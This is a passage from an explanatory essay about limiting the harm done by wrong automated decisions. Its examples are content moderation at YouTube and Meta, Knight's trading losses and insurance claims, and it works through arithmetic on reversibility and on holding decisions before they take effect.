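For a wrongly removed holiday photograph, f is close to zero. If the company restores all 60,000 such photographs the same afternoon, how fast its model removed them hardly matters. If the company instead waits for appeals, and users appeal 3% of removals as they did at YouTube, it will learn of 1,800 of them, and the other 58,200 will stay down. To reverse removals in bulk, the company therefore needs a record of which model version made each decision and which rule it applied, so that engineers can find the affected posts without waiting for complaints.

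Knight's trades had a large f, because the firm bought and sold shares at market prices and other traders relied on those deals. Disconnecting the software stopped new orders but left Knight holding the positions. The No Kings suspension also had a large f, even though Meta could restore the account, because the day of action went on without it. A false accusation of child sexual exploitation can keep hurting someone long after the company apologizes.

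A company can therefore let software act quickly where mistakes are easy to undo, and slow it down elsewhere. YouTube did this in 2020 when it generally issued no strikes, the penalties that count against a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed. A creator whose video was wrongly removed lost it for a while, but the mistake did not usually threaten the channel. Meta keeps people involved in appeals against disabled accounts and in reports to law enforcement. Reviewing a report before it reaches the police can prevent harm, but an appeal begins after the user has lost the account, so it can only end the harm.

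Another option is to delay an action after the model has decided on it. If the company holds each decision for a fixed time before it takes effect, and can cancel the ones it is holding, then

wrong decisions that take effect = decisions per hour × error rate × (hours to stop − hours held).

If a moderation system makes 200,000 decisions an hour with a 5% error rate, and it takes six hours to stop the system, holding each decision for five hours reduces the number of mistakes that reach users from 60,000 to 10,000, and holding each for six hours reduces it to zero. A social network can't wait that long to hide a violent threat, but it could hide the post immediately and hold the decision to disable the account.

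The insurance office could delay its decisions more easily, since few customers expect an answer within the hour. If its model misreads a clause that affects 20 claims a day, the supervisor who rereads 5% of the files has about an 87% chance of seeing at least one of the mistakes within two days. If the office paid approved claims at once but held refusals for two working days, it could usually withdraw wrong refusals before any customer received a letter, provided it recognized the mistake and found the other affected claims in that time.
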